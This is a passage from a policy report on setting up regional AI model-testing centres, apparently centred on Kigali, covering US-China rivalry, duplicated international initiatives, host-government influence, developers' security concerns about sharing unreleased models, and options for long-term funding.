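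The rivalry could still make it harder for a regional centre to get access to unreleased models. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days with a model before release. They have no similar arrangement with Shanghai, and would probably be reluctant to share an unreleased model with a centre that relied on Chinese money or computers. Chinese developers might likewise be reluctant to share theirs with a centre that relied on American money or computers.

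Rivalry also makes an independent tester more valuable. When a ministry is choosing between an American and a Chinese chatbot, each supplier will say the other's product is unsafe. A regional centre can compare the two through public accounts, and can often download the Chinese model. Several participants at Brookings thought China had helped other countries more by releasing models than through diplomacy. This work requires no secrets from either government. The centre would earn more trust if it published its scoring rules before the test and tested both products in the same week.

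Some researchers want the UN to bring the rival efforts together. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) proposes a global system centred on the UN, because its contributors considered AI governance increasingly fragmented. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the contributors, who included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, so developers had a say in the design. Participants at Brookings doubted that the UN could achieve much without American and Chinese cooperation on specific problems. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing bodies.

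### Duplicated work

Several initiatives already need coordinating. In Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, called on organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. Eastleigh Voice reported that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a separate UN network on AI capacity-building by July 2026. An African government could soon have invitations from the UN, WAICO, the African Union, Rwanda and the International Network.

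Taking part in these bodies uses staff time. An official who attends four meetings a year for each of five bodies, at three days per meeting including preparation, spends 60 working days on them. For a country with one AI official, this is more than a quarter of the working year. The UN's financing plan warned of similar problems with money, including duplicated administration, competition between funds and spending that does not match what countries need.

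Some repetition is worthwhile, because a second team may find the first team's mistakes. The centres could agree that each leads on certain languages or types of harm and repeats a small sample of the others' tests. A centre in Kigali might lead on Kinyarwanda, one in Kenya on mobile-money fraud, and one in Southeast Asia on scams in its own region. They would need to use compatible software and record the same details about each model, or they would get different scores from the same test, as the International Network did early on.

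A small government should probably join one body that runs tests in a language it uses, and read what the others publish. It can send an official to the others' meetings when a decision that affects it is on the agenda.

### The influence of the host

Whoever hosts a testing centre gains influence over it. Rwanda's government would be both host and customer, and it would have an interest in the result if the centre tested a welfare system in Kigali. The government also has ties to the AI industry through President Paul Kagame, who helped to launch the AI for Good Global Commission, a UN-backed group whose members include executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Those contacts could help Rwanda negotiate access to models, but other countries would want assurance that they could not delay an unfavourable report.

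The members could reduce this risk in the founding agreement. They could appoint the director jointly, let any member propose a test, and require the centre to publish a report after a fixed period even if the host objects. They could also keep a second copy of the software and public test questions in another country. If Rwanda closed the centre or fell out with its neighbours, another member could continue the work.

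Each member should keep its own patient records. If Kenya wanted to test a medical chatbot on real questions from its clinics, the centre could send the software to Nairobi and receive only the scores. Kenya would need an engineer for a few days, but it would not have to trust Rwanda with private data. Running some tests at home would also address the worry that access without control can leave countries dependent on others.

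### Developers' security concerns

A company takes a larger risk when it shares an unreleased model with a regional centre than with one national institute. More people from more governments are involved, and a leak may be hard to trace. A member state could also learn how to carry out an attack that the testers were trying to prevent. These are good reasons for caution, but a company that would prefer not to be tested could also use them as an excuse.

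The centre can do most local tests on public products, without sensitive access. For the few tests that need such access, staff could use the developer's computers under supervision, so no copy of the model would be kept in Kigali. The centre could limit this work to a few named people and give member governments the conclusions without the dangerous details.

Such an arrangement would create two classes of member unless the access rules were fair. If only Rwandan staff could see the model, other countries would rely on Rwanda much as they rely on Britain now. The members could instead choose the testers jointly and rotate the posts, though each rotation would require new security checks and remove an experienced person.

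### Paying for tests after the first grant

Announcements of AI funding are a poor guide to what a centre can spend. In 2025 a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. The UN's financing plan lists this among several recent promises, but notes that some announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. The UN also noted that even if the African fund eventually covered all 54 countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still be left out.

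The UN's plan envisages a temporary fund that closes once it has met its goals. That may suit the construction of a small computing centre, but testers will still need salaries and query budgets after the fund closes. The Global Fund for AI could pay to set up a regional centre if the centre's members agreed to cover the running costs. If a centre cost $2 million a year, 20 members would each pay $100,000. If five left, the remaining 15 would each pay about $133,000, which might persuade another to leave. A reserve worth one year's spending would give the centre time to replace members that left.

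Guterres also suggested that technology platforms voluntarily donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower rate. A platform that disliked a test result could stop paying, so the contributions would be safer in a general fund with many other donors than in the budget of the centre that tests the platform's products.

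His plan describes two further methods that have worked in global health. One is to pay recipients when they reach agreed targets. The choice of target would matter for a testing centre, because paying for each completed test would reward short, easy ones. Paying for each approved product would be worse. A better target might be the share of member governments' requests that the centre answered before those governments had to decide whether to buy.

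The other method is to sell bonds that donors later repay. Donors to the vaccine alliance Gavi made legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and bonds backed by those pledges nearly doubled its funding in the first five years. Vaccinating more children early has lasting benefits. A testing centre would gain much less from spending its future income early, because a test result from the first year will be of little use for a model released in the tenth. Long-term pledges without the bonds would suit the centre better, because they would let it keep its staff and test each new model as it arrived.
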